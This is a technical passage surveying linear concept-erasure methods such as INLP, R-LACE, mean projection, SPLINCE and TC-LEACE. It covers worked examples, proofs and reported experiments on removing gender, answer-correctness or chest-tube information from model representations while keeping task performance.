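$$\frac{(w \cdot \Delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\Sigma w$ must be parallel to $\Delta$, so $w$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. In the example, $w$ points along $(1, -0.8)$. Logistic regression finds the same direction when the groups are normal with a shared covariance.

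An INLP round removes the component along these weights. The difference between the group averages then becomes

$$\Delta - \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w = (1, 0) - \frac{1}{1.64}(1, -0.8) \approx (0.39,\ 0.49)$$

After one round, $\Delta$ keeps about 62% of its original length, and a new classifier is right 59% of the time. A second round would lower accuracy to 50%, but only by deleting the last remaining dimension. Removing $\Delta$ instead lowers accuracy to 50% in one step and leaves the second entry intact. No classifier can beat guessing from that entry, because it has the same distribution in both groups.

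The two directions coincide only if $\Sigma$ stretches $\Delta$ without turning it, as when all entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the largest variance in any direction is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine between $w$ and $\Delta$ can be as low as $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.6 for the example, where $\kappa = 9$, and 0.02 for $\kappa = 10{,}000$. Jin and colleagues measured ratios of about 91,000 and 310,000 on two data sets with V-JEPA2, a video model. With ratios this high, the first round would in the worst case leave almost the whole difference in place.

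A penalty on the length of the weights reduces the tilt, because it replaces $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ with $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights in the example become proportional to $(2, -0.8)$. The classifier's accuracy drops from 80% to 76%, but projecting out its weights leaves only 37% of the mean difference instead of 62%.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use classifiers to decode brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to a brain source with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. It locates the signal by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, a step called the Haufe transformation. In the example, $\Sigma$ times $(1, -0.8)$ is $(0.36, 0)$, which points along $\Delta$ again. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their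 impact on pattern classification* looked for the effect in brain scans and found that classifiers gave higher weights to locations with higher noise correlations. The average rank correlation was only 0.045, but it was consistent across participants.

### R-LACE and the best direction for regression

Each INLP round finds the predictor with the lowest loss and deletes its direction, without checking how well the next predictor will do. R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) instead looks for the deletion that hurts the best remaining predictor most. Ravfogel and colleagues write this as a game between two players with opposite goals:

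$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(z_n,\ g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the predictor's weights, $z_n$ is the attribute label of $x_n$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The function $g^{-1}$ turns a score into a prediction, such as a probability in logistic regression. The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains every orthogonal projection that removes $k$ dimensions. One player adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss and the other adjusts $P$ to raise it. The user chooses $k$, ideally the smallest value that hides the attribute.

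For linear regression, the game has an exact solution. Let the rows of $X$ be the representations and $z$ the labels, both mean-centered. The best direction to remove is $X^\top z$, the covariance between the representations and the labels. If $P$ is the projection that removes it, then $PX^\top z = 0$. The least-squares weights for the projected data, $(PX^\top XP)^+PX^\top z$, are therefore also zero, so the best predictor always outputs the average label. No other projection can give a higher loss, because zero weights are always available. Removing one direction is therefore enough for any data distribution.

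INLP's first round removes the direction of the regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top z$, which generally differs from the direction of $X^\top z$. For an attribute with two values, $X^\top z$ is a multiple of $\Delta$ and the regression weights are a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the two directions compared in the example. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that INLP will eventually make regression impossible but may remove more dimensions than it needs to.

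They also prove that INLP is optimal for another type of predictor, one that maximizes a Rayleigh quotient:

$$\frac{\theta^\top A\,\theta}{\theta^\top \theta}$$

for a fixed symmetric matrix $A$. The best $\theta$ is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue. Once it is gone, the best remaining choice is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on, so removing $k$ directions one at a time gives the same result as choosing all $k$ together. Partial least squares, the older method that INLP resembles, is of this type, with $A = X^\top z z^\top X$. Its first direction is $X^\top z$. INLP would thus remove the mean difference in its first round if it trained its predictor to maximize covariance with the labels instead of to minimize errors.

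### How R-LACE searches for the direction

Logistic regression has no such formula, so R-LACE has to search. The difficulty is that $\mathcal{P}_k$ is not convex: a matrix halfway between two projections is usually not a projection. For example, the average of a projection that deletes the first of two entries and one that deletes the second is half the identity matrix, which deletes neither. R-LACE fills these gaps by also allowing matrices that remove several directions partially. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, contains every symmetric $P$ for which the eigenvalues of $I - P$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $k$. The search repeats three steps:

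1. Change $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Change $P$ slightly to raise it.
3. Move $P$ back to the nearest point of the Fantope, by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1.

At the end, the algorithm turns $P$ into a true projection by deleting the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

These alternating steps can circle around the solution without reaching it, and the loss did not converge smoothly in the experiments. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore regularly froze $P$, trained a new classifier to convergence, and stopped the optimization once that classifier did no better on development data than guessing the majority class. They found such a $P$ in every experiment, but the algorithm does not guarantee one.

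R-LACE optimizes a single objective, whereas INLP optimizes a sequence of separate ones. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives R-LACE's criterion as a special case of a more general objective, but describes INLP only as a "hard sequential counterpart".

On the GloVe gender data, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 directions in the same comparison, although it needed only 14 rounds in the rerun by Haghighatkhah and colleagues. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues first compressed BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions.

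| Treatment of BERT's vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |

Always guessing the majority gender would be right 53.52% of the time. Removing INLP's first direction hardly affected gender accuracy, while removing R-LACE's first direction reduced it to chance. In the two rows with 100 directions, both methods removed a third of the dimensions, but R-LACE lost about 2 points of profession accuracy and INLP lost 7. The number of dimensions removed does not alone explain INLP's loss, because its directions carried more of the information that the profession classifier used. In a version of BERT that the team had fine-tuned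 to predict professions, neither method reduced profession accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

Removing a single direction closed only a quarter of the TPR gap, and removing 99 more made little difference. Most of the gap evidently does not depend on whether a linear classifier can predict gender from the whole data set.

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small photographs of faces, where the effect is visible. Removing a single direction brought classifiers for glasses, smiles, beards and three other attributes to within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. For smiles, the projection blurred the area around the mouth. For glasses, it added something like sunglasses to every face. This hides the attribute just as well as deleting the glasses would, because a classifier can only use features that differ between faces with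 glasses and faces without them.

### Projecting out the difference between means

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found the same direction as the regression proof without optimization. Their mean projection removes the direction between the two group averages, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so both groups have the same average afterwards. For $k$ classes, it removes $k - 1$ such directions.

The 2022 argument against INLP concerns the support vector machine, the classifier used in the word-vector experiments. If a flat boundary can separate the two groups, the one with the widest margin depends only on the outermost points of each group. The points further inside, usually the large majority, have no influence on its direction, whereas they all affect the group's average. Removing the classifier's direction guarantees only that the groups can no longer be separated perfectly, and a single misclassified word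 is enough to meet that condition.

In the GloVe experiment with three classes, mean projection reduced accuracy to 34.18%, slightly below the 34.9% that INLP reached after 12 rounds. With two classes, removing one direction reduced accuracy to 50.6%, about the same as INLP reached after 14 rounds. Mean projection also changed the vectors much less than INLP did.

| Measure | Before | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
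|---|---|---|---|
| Changed neighbours of random words (of 120) | – | 43 | 8 |
| Changed neighbours of first names (of 66) | – | 56 | 24 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |

Mean projection gave first names 24 new neighbours, of which 14 were other first names, including five of the opposite gender. This is what one would hope to see after removing gender. INLP gave them 56 new neighbours, of which 46 were not ordinary first names. The almost equal scores in the last row suggest that INLP's extra rounds did little to remove gender from the neighbourhoods.

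For the biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed one mean difference within each of the 28 professions, so they removed at most 28 directions, whereas INLP ran for 100 to 300 rounds. With FastText vectors, mean projection had higher accuracy than INLP (75.6% against 73.6%) and a smaller TPR gap (0.092 against 0.103). With BERT, its accuracy was slightly higher (75.2% against 74.7%), but the gap was also larger (0.083 against 0.065). For the bag of words, they report a gap of only 0.001. This figure deserves caution, because sampling error alone should produce a larger root mean square over 28 professions.

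The approach also works for attributes with many values. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used it to remove dependency labels from BERT's representations, a new probe's accuracy fell from 76.77% to 14.33%, close to the 11.44% from always guessing the most common label. INLP lowered accuracy to 9.73% but removed many more directions. Even so, by their count, 125 papers since 2024 cite INLP without mentioning either mean projection or LEACE.

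### The rise in word-similarity scores

A result on SimLex-999 seemed to favour INLP. This benchmark contains 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and its score is the correlation between those ratings and the cosines between the word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, the score for GloVe rose from 0.373 to 0.489. INLP's developers suggested that the original vectors contain a strong gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. If so, the later rounds might be removing subtle traces of gender that remain after mean projection.

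Haghighatkhah and colleagues found reasons to doubt this. Only 62 of the 999 pairs contain a word whose meaning explicitly includes gender. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already close to chance. They then replaced the later rounds with projections that removed random directions, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Treatment | SimLex-999 score |
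|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| Mean projection | 0.385 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random | 0.478 |
| 8 INLP rounds, then 27 random | 0.486 |
| 35 INLP rounds | 0.489 |

Random projections alone produced almost two thirds of INLP's gain. Mean projection or eight rounds of INLP, followed by random projections, produced nearly all of it, and full INLP's score lies within the 95% range of both combinations. The later rounds of INLP can therefore raise the score even if they remove no gender information.

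Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the gain to the loss of dimensions in general. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they weighted the random draws towards directions in which the vectors vary most. Deleting such directions can change the cosines between many word pairs at once. Deleting 35 of 300 dimensions uniformly at random would probably have much less effect. In the R-LACE study, removing a single direction barely changed the score, from 0.399 to 0.392.

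### Outliers and small samples

A few extreme points can pull a group's average away from most of its members. Suppose 100 male words all lie at $(1, 0)$, 99 female words lie at $(0, 0)$, and one female word lies at $(0, 100)$. The outlier moves the female average to $(0, 1)$, so mean projection removes the direction $(1, -1)$. The male words land at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the 99 female words stay at $(0, 0)$, and the outlier lands at $(50, 50)$. Both groups now have the same average, but a boundary between $(0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ still classifies 199 of the 200 words correctly.

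Whether gender is linearly guarded here depends on the definition. A 2023 proof shows that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when its class means are equal, if classifiers are judged by a convex loss, which heavily penalizes the huge error on the outlier. Mean projection has failed by the 2020 definition, which counts only correct answers.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a version of the median for several dimensions. A point's depth is the smallest number of group members on either side of any flat boundary through it, counting those on the boundary. The Tukey median is the deepest point. In the example, the medians are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the method removes the first entry. All the words except the outlier then lie at $(0, 0)$, and the best classifier gets only 101 of 200 right.

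They prove that, after removing the line between two points with depths $t_-$ and $t_+$ in their groups, every linear classifier makes at least $\min(t_-, t_+)$ mistakes. In the example, this bound is 99, and the best classifier makes exactly 99 mistakes. A Tukey median of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions always has a depth of at least $n/(d+1)$. For 7,500 words per gender and 300 dimensions, removing the line between the Tukey medians is therefore guaranteed to cause only 25 mistakes among 15,000 words. They also construct groups of this size that a linear classifier can separate with at most 25 mistakes, whichever direction one removes, so no other single projection can guarantee more. Using the Tukey medians is thus nearly optimal in the worst case, although the guarantee is very weak.

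The Tukey median also takes too long to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions, and faster approximations weaken the guarantee. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested only mean projection and recommend it for practical use. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest detecting and removing outliers before computing the means.

Mean projection can also fail if there are too few labelled examples, even without outliers. Jin and colleagues generated random vectors with 1,024 independent entries and labelled each one by whether its first entry was positive. They estimated the difference between the class means from one sample, projected it out, and trained a new classifier on other data. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was still 0.881 when they estimated the means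 from 100 examples, and fell to 0.572 when they used 8,000.

This happens because small errors in 1,024 entries add up. With 50 examples per group, the true mean difference has a length of about 1.6 and the error in its estimate about 6.4, so the estimated direction is mostly noise. With 4,000 per group, the error shrinks to about 0.7. The GloVe experiment had about 5,000 training words per class and only 300 dimensions, which helps explain why mean projection worked so well on unseen words.

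### What the number of rounds measures

If INLP needs many rounds because its directions are tilted, their number does not show how many dimensions encode the attribute. Jin and colleagues prove this with two independent normal variables, $S$ and $N$. The attribute is the sign of $S$, and the representation is

$$x = (S + aN,\ N)$$

If $a = 0$, one round of INLP with a regression classifier removes the attribute completely. For any other $a$, the weights tilt towards $(1, -a)$ and INLP needs two rounds, which delete the entire representation. The mean difference points along $(1, 0)$ for every $a$, and removing that one direction leaves only $N$, which contains no information about the attribute.

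In a larger version of this experiment, the attribute depended on two of eight dimensions. A procedure like INLP stopped after two rounds in the original coordinates. With unevenly stretched coordinates, the procedure removed all eight dimensions in all 200 trials.

The same thing happened with V-JEPA2's features, from which a classifier can predict whether a hand in an image is touching an object. Before removal, the AUC was 0.822 in all coordinate systems. After ten rounds of removal, a new classifier averaged an AUC of 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in stretched ones, although both contain the same information. The AUC was higher in the stretched coordinates in all 25 comparisons.

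The opposite inference is equally unsafe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models internally distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They trained probes on the models' vectors at the last word of each answer to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and then tried to remove the distinction from five models.

| Model | AUC before removal | After R-LACE | After 32 INLP rounds |
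|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

R-LACE brought all five models to chance by removing one direction from each, while 32 rounds of INLP left a usable signal in the three largest. INLP probably struggled partly because it overfit. Its first classifier reached an AUC of 1.00 on GPT-2's training data, but probes reached only 0.77 on unseen questions. Much of what the classifier learned was therefore specific to the training examples, and removing its direction lowered the training AUC only to 0.94.

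Other tests by Cho and colleagues suggest that one direction was enough because correct and incorrect answers form two clouds of similar shape around different averages. On Qwen2-7B, a classifier that only compared an answer's distances to the two averages did as well as logistic regression, and giving each group two or three centres made the results worse.

Cho and colleagues point out that R-LACE's success does not show that the models use only one dimension to represent correctness. Two groups have only one mean difference, however many dimensions the models use to produce it. A separate experiment tested how many dimensions of the vectors had to be swapped between correct and incorrect answers to reverse a classifier's prediction. Swapping one to five dimensions worked best.

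### INLP as a baseline in 2026

INLP remains a common point of comparison. *MANCE* (2026), which removes attributes from text and image representations, lists INLP and LEACE as linear baselines. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares 20 INLP directions with 20 random ones, and LEACE's single direction with one random direction, so each control has the same number of directions as its method.

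Duan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C²U in RAG*, tested INLP and LEACE on document search. The goal was to change the query's vector to keep documents about an unwanted topic out of the top five results, without harming other searches. Each method learned from 400 labelled examples. Averaged over five data sets, INLP reduced the share of target queries that returned an unwanted document by 5.70 percentage points, and LEACE reduced it by 9.12.

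LEACE's lead comes entirely from one data set, Amazon reviews, where it achieved 36.58 points of suppression against INLP's 12.17. INLP suppressed more on three of the other four. The two methods differ more consistently in their side effects. For queries unrelated to the topic, INLP lowered the share with a relevant result in the top five by 2.24 points on average, about the same as a random edit (2.08), while LEACE lowered it by 0.31. Both methods made unwanted documents more likely to appear in these unrelated searches, by 11.85 points for INLP and 6.44 for LEACE.

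## Damage when the attribute is correlated with the task (2022 to 2026)

Mean projection and R-LACE usually pick a better direction than INLP, but all three can hurt task performance when the attribute is correlated with the task label. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women and most surgeons are men, profession partly predicts gender, so removing everything that predicts gender also removes some information about profession.

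This can happen even when the vectors also contain features that encode only gender and are enough to predict it perfectly. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may still use profession.

### Why a perfect gender probe also uses profession

Suppose each vector has two entries. The first encodes profession (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons) and the second encodes gender (positive for women, negative for men). The data contain six people:

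| Person | Vector | After projecting out (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse A | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse B | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Male nurse | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Male surgeon A | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon B | (−1, −2) | (0.32, −0.24) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |

A probe with the weights $(0, 1)$ uses only gender and classifies everyone correctly. Female nurse A and male surgeon A are nearest to its boundary, each at a distance of 0.8. A probe with the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ also classifies everyone correctly, and nobody is closer to its boundary than 1. A support vector machine therefore selects the second probe, because it has the wider margin.

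The general result rests on three assumptions:

- The vector consists of two separate blocks, $x = (x_Y, x_Z)$, where $x_Y$ holds the task features and $x_Z$ the features that change when the attribute changes.
- A linear classifier can predict the attribute perfectly from $x_Z$ alone.
- Among the training points nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only $x_Z$, a linear classifier can also predict the attribute from $x_Y$.

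According to the lemma, the maximum-margin probe gives nonzero weight to $x_Y$ when the encoder is fixed and the boundary passes through the origin.

To prove it, Kumar and colleagues tilt the clean probe slightly towards the task features while keeping the length of its weights constant. If the tilt is an angle $\varphi$, the nearest points in the example lie at a distance of

$$0.8\cos\varphi + 0.6\sin\varphi$$

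from the new boundary. For a small angle, the cosine hardly falls, while the sine grows in proportion to the angle, so the distance increases. It reaches 0.89 at 10 degrees and its maximum of 1 at about 37 degrees, where the weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$. People further from the boundary may move closer to it, but a small enough tilt never makes them the nearest.

If the attribute has only one feature of its own, the third assumption is also necessary. Adding a male nurse at $(0.6, -0.8)$ and a female surgeon at $(-0.6, 0.8)$ would keep the probe at $(0, 1)$, because any tilt would bring two of the four nearest people closer to the boundary. The probe's direction depends on which people are nearest the boundary, not on how many are in each group. Correlation makes a tilt more likely because, when male nurses and female surgeons are rare, there may be none among the nearest points.

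### What the first projection does to the task

INLP now projects out $(0.6, 0.8)$. Female nurse B has a dot product of 2.2 with this vector, so she moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(-0.32, 0.24)$. The male nurse has a dot product of −1 and moves from $(1, -2)$ to $(1.6, -1.2)$. Before the projection, a profession classifier that uses only the sign of the first entry ignored gender and labeled both of them nurses. Afterwards, it labels her a surgeon and him a nurse, so its output now depends on gender.

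Retraining the classifier may not help. After the projection, every woman except nurse A has a negative first entry, and every man except surgeon A has a positive one. If most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, the best retrained classifier labels people with a negative first entry as nurses, which amounts to predicting profession from gender. Gender can also still be decoded, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension.

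The theorem of Kumar and colleagues describes both stages. In the first round, a tilted probe mixes the two blocks, so that the new task features and the new attribute features each depend on both sets of old features. No later projection can undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. In an extreme case, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely, the probe uses only the task features, and the first round damages the task while leaving the attribute untouched. The second part of the theorem shows that INLP eventually removes all information, which matters in practice only if it runs for that many rounds.

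The assumptions are partly realistic. Real networks do not store task and attribute in separate entries, but the two sets of features only need to occupy orthogonal subspaces, because rotating the coordinates does not change the margins or the projections. Near-perfect separation is common, as with gender in GloVe vectors and in BERT's vectors of biographies. The problem gets worse when the attribute's own features are not fully predictive, because the probe then gains accuracy by using the task features. The condition on the nearest points is hard to check in real data, where nobody knows which features belong to the task and which to the attribute. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary only after very long training without a penalty on the weights.

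### Experiments on classifiers that ignore the attribute

Because of these doubts, Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments that did not rely on the assumptions. Each began with a clean task classifier, trained only on examples with a single value of the attribute so that it could not learn to use the attribute. If INLP removed only the attribute, this classifier should perform as well after the projection as before. They froze the classifier and varied $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute agree. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the two are uncorrelated, and at $\kappa = 1$ they always match.

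For three of the four data sets, the representations came from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The fourth data set was synthetic. Each sentence in it was represented by the sum of its GloVe word vectors, and sentences with number words tended to be longer.

| Data set | Task | Attribute | Task accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% for every $\kappa$ |
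| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance for every $\kappa$ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention a user? | Author's gender | Below 60% for every $\kappa$ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% for every $\kappa$ above 0.5 |

On the synthetic data, accuracy fell faster when $\kappa$ was higher, which fits the theory. But it fell to 50% even with no correlation, so part of the damage must come from the number of rounds rather than the overlap between task and attribute.

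Stopping INLP when task accuracy first drops is also risky, because the classifier may by then rely on the attribute more than it did originally. Using the synthetic data, Kumar and colleagues changed a sentence's length directly and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability moved. At $\kappa = 0.8$, task accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, changing the length shifted the prediction by about 25%, more than before INLP.

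These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing, which infers that a model uses an attribute if removing it lowers accuracy. Here accuracy dropped although the classifiers did not use the attribute. Comparing with the removal of random directions would probably not reveal the error, since removing directions partly aligned with the task should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

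For data in which nobody can edit the attribute, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses only the minority group, meaning the examples that go against the correlation, such as male nurses and female surgeons. If $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is the classifier's accuracy on this group and $\mathrm{Acc}_*$ that of a clean classifier, the score is

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f}{\mathrm{Acc}_*}\,\right|$$

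A classifier that correctly classifies 60% of the minority group, when a clean one correctly classifies 80%, has a score of 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score correlated well (0.83) with the direct measurement. The score for the gender and length probes, which swaps the roles of task and attribute, rose close to its maximum of 1 in the early rounds of INLP, so the probes were relying heavily on task features.

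However, the score can miss the failure in the six-person example. After the projection, the frozen profession classifier still classifies the male nurse and the female surgeon correctly. Its errors are in the majority group, which the score excludes, so $\psi$ is zero. Comparing accuracy in all four combinations of task and attribute would reveal the problem.

Kumar and colleagues blame the probe and conjecture that any removal method based on one will fail in similar ways. But their results on adversarial training suggest a more basic difficulty. On MultiNLI, the attribute probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on $\kappa$. This is expected, because a representation that predicts the task perfectly also predicts the attribute with accuracy $\kappa$. Any method that reduced the probe's accuracy to chance would therefore damage performance on the task.

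### Guarded overall, readable within a profession

The conflict appears in a larger population even without a probe. Suppose 40% of people are female nurses at $(1, 2)$, 40% are male surgeons at $(-1, -2)$, 10% are male nurses at $(1, -2)$, and 10% are female surgeons at $(-1, 2)$. The average woman is at $(0.6, 2)$ and the average man is at $(-0.6, -2)$. These averages differ in the first entry only because more women than men are nurses.

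Mean projection removes the direction $(0.6, 2)$. What remains is each person's position in the direction at right angles to it, which is proportional to $2x_1 - 0.6x_2$:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Surgeons | −3.2 | −0.8 |

Both genders now have an average of zero, so gender is linearly guarded under the 2023 definition, which uses convex losses. It is not guarded under the 2020 definition, because the sign still reveals the profession, and profession alone predicts gender with 80% accuracy. Among nurses, and likewise among surgeons, the position separates women from men perfectly. Before the projection, the first entry was the same for all nurses, so the removal has made this profession signal depend on gender.

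He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that some such dependence is unavoidable. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the two groups in the share with task label 1. In the example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, so $\beta = 0.6$. Suppose a linear score averages $g_1$ among nurses and $g_0$ among surgeons, and that these averages are the same for women and men. The overall averages of women and men then differ by

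$$\beta\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

Linear guarding over the whole data set requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, and the average score no longer distinguishes nurses from surgeons. A linear score that does distinguish them must therefore have different averages for women and men within at least one profession. In the example, the average score is 2.4 lower for women than for men in both professions, which exactly cancels the effect of more women being nurses.

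The conflict does not depend on linearity. He et al. also prove that if the vectors are independent of the attribute, any score computed from them that still predicts a correlated task must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same task label. For classifiers, this is a known result in the fairness literature. Even when the task and attribute are uncorrelated, vectors that are independent of the attribute overall can still reveal it within a task class. For example, if $Y$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin flips and a vector records only whether they match, the vector alone gives no information about $Z$, but combined with $Y$ it determines $Z$ exactly.

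This also explains why hiding an attribute does not ensure equal error rates. If independent normal noise with variance 1 is added to both entries in the example, a classifier that uses only the profession entry recognizes 84% of both female and male nurses. After mean projection, a classifier with its threshold at zero recognizes about 65% of female nurses and 94% of male nurses, a TPR gap of 29 percentage points.

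In practice, a task classifier may already use gender as a shortcut, in which case removing gender can reduce the gap, as it did in the 2020 biographies experiment. The result depends on which effect is larger. Guarding over the whole data set is the linear counterpart of the fairness criterion demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Equal error rates correspond to equalized odds, which requires the two groups to have the same distribution of predictions within each true label.

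A partial remedy is to train each round's probe within one profession, as INLP's developers did in 2020. Among nurses, the average woman in the example is at $(1, 2)$ and the average man at $(1, -2)$. They differ only in the second entry, so the first does not help a probe predict gender. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes gender and leaves profession intact. Kumar and colleagues instead gave INLP data in which task and attribute were correlated, so their experiments do not show how well this remedy works.

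It follows from the same proof that the remedy linearly guards gender within each profession but not over the whole data set, since the remaining profession entry still predicts gender for 80% of people. With 28 professions, the remedy may also take many rounds, because the direction that separates women from men can differ between professions.

### SPLINCE: preserving the covariance with the task

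Another response is to keep linear guarding over the whole data set but explicitly protect the task. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) had criticized existing methods for also removing part of the features the task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, an oblique projection that makes the covariance between the vectors and the attribute zero while leaving the vectors' covariance with the task label unchanged.

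For an attribute with two values, call the covariance with the attribute $c$ and the covariance with the task label $d$. The projection has the form

$$P = I - \frac{c\,a^\top}{a \cdot c}, \qquad a \cdot d = 0$$

This gives $Pc = 0$ and $Pd = d$, as required. In high dimensions, many vectors $a$ satisfy the condition, and SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least on average. Holstege and colleagues prove that this solution is unique.

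With labels of 1 and −1, the example has $c = (0.6, 2)$ and $d = (1, 1.2)$. Mean projection shrinks $d$, the covariance with profession, to about $(0.59, -0.18)$, while SPLINCE preserves it exactly. SPLINCE moves female nurses to $(0.625, 0.75)$ and male nurses to $(2.5, 3)$, with the surgeons at the opposite points. Male nurses are four times as far from the origin as female nurses, as they are after mean projection. SPLINCE changes the scale and direction of the remaining information but does not hide gender within the professions. He and colleagues proved that it cannot do so while also guarding gender over the whole data set.

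For the same reason, SPLINCE makes no difference to some classifiers. As with an orthogonal projection, a linear classifier with weights $u$ on the projected vectors is equivalent to one with weights $P^\top u$ on the original vectors. Because $P$ deletes only the direction $c$, $P^\top u$ can be any vector orthogonal to $c$, regardless of the direction along which $P$ projects. Holstege and colleagues prove that projections that delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions when the last layer is linear, has no penalty on its weights and is retrained to the optimum.

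SPLINCE can therefore help linear classifiers only if the later layers stay fixed or are retrained with a penalty on large weights. With such a penalty, the layout of the vectors matters because a classifier needs larger weights to use small differences between them. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed other methods on the biographies and on WinoBias, which tests whether a language model relies on stereotypes to link pronouns to occupations.

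SPLINCE fails when $c$ and $d$ are parallel, because no projection can delete one and keep the other. When they are nearly parallel, it can preserve the covariance only by moving some vectors a long way. If 95% of women and 5% of men in the example were nurses, $\beta$ would be 0.9, and SPLINCE would move the male nurses from $(1, -2)$ to $(10, 18)$. There is no better choice with only two entries, but in a real representation, other features may allow a smaller change.

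### Leakage within a diagnosis

He and colleagues instead change what the method has to hide. In their example, a hospital shares X-ray representations so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without learning whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Chest tubes treat pneumothorax, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess whether the patient has one. He and colleagues accept that inference and try to prevent the representation from revealing more.

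Their method, TC-LEACE, is a version of LEACE that removes, for each diagnosis, the difference between the average representations of patients with and without a tube. With two diagnoses, it deletes at most two directions. Fitting it requires both diagnosis and tube labels, but the hospital can then apply the same transformation to new representations without knowing the diagnosis. In the population of nurses and surgeons, it would map all nurses to one point and all surgeons to another.

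The experiment used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed a pneumothorax, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 showed both, so $\beta$ is about 0.77. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The figures are AUCs on patients whose data was not used to fit the removal method or the classifiers.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
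|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, with a nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The first two rows use the better of a linear and a nonlinear attacker. The second row shows that LEACE leaves leakage beyond what the diagnosis explains, since the attacker still reaches an AUC of 0.771 for the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The first row alone does not reveal this, because knowing only the diagnosis already gives an AUC of 0.886.

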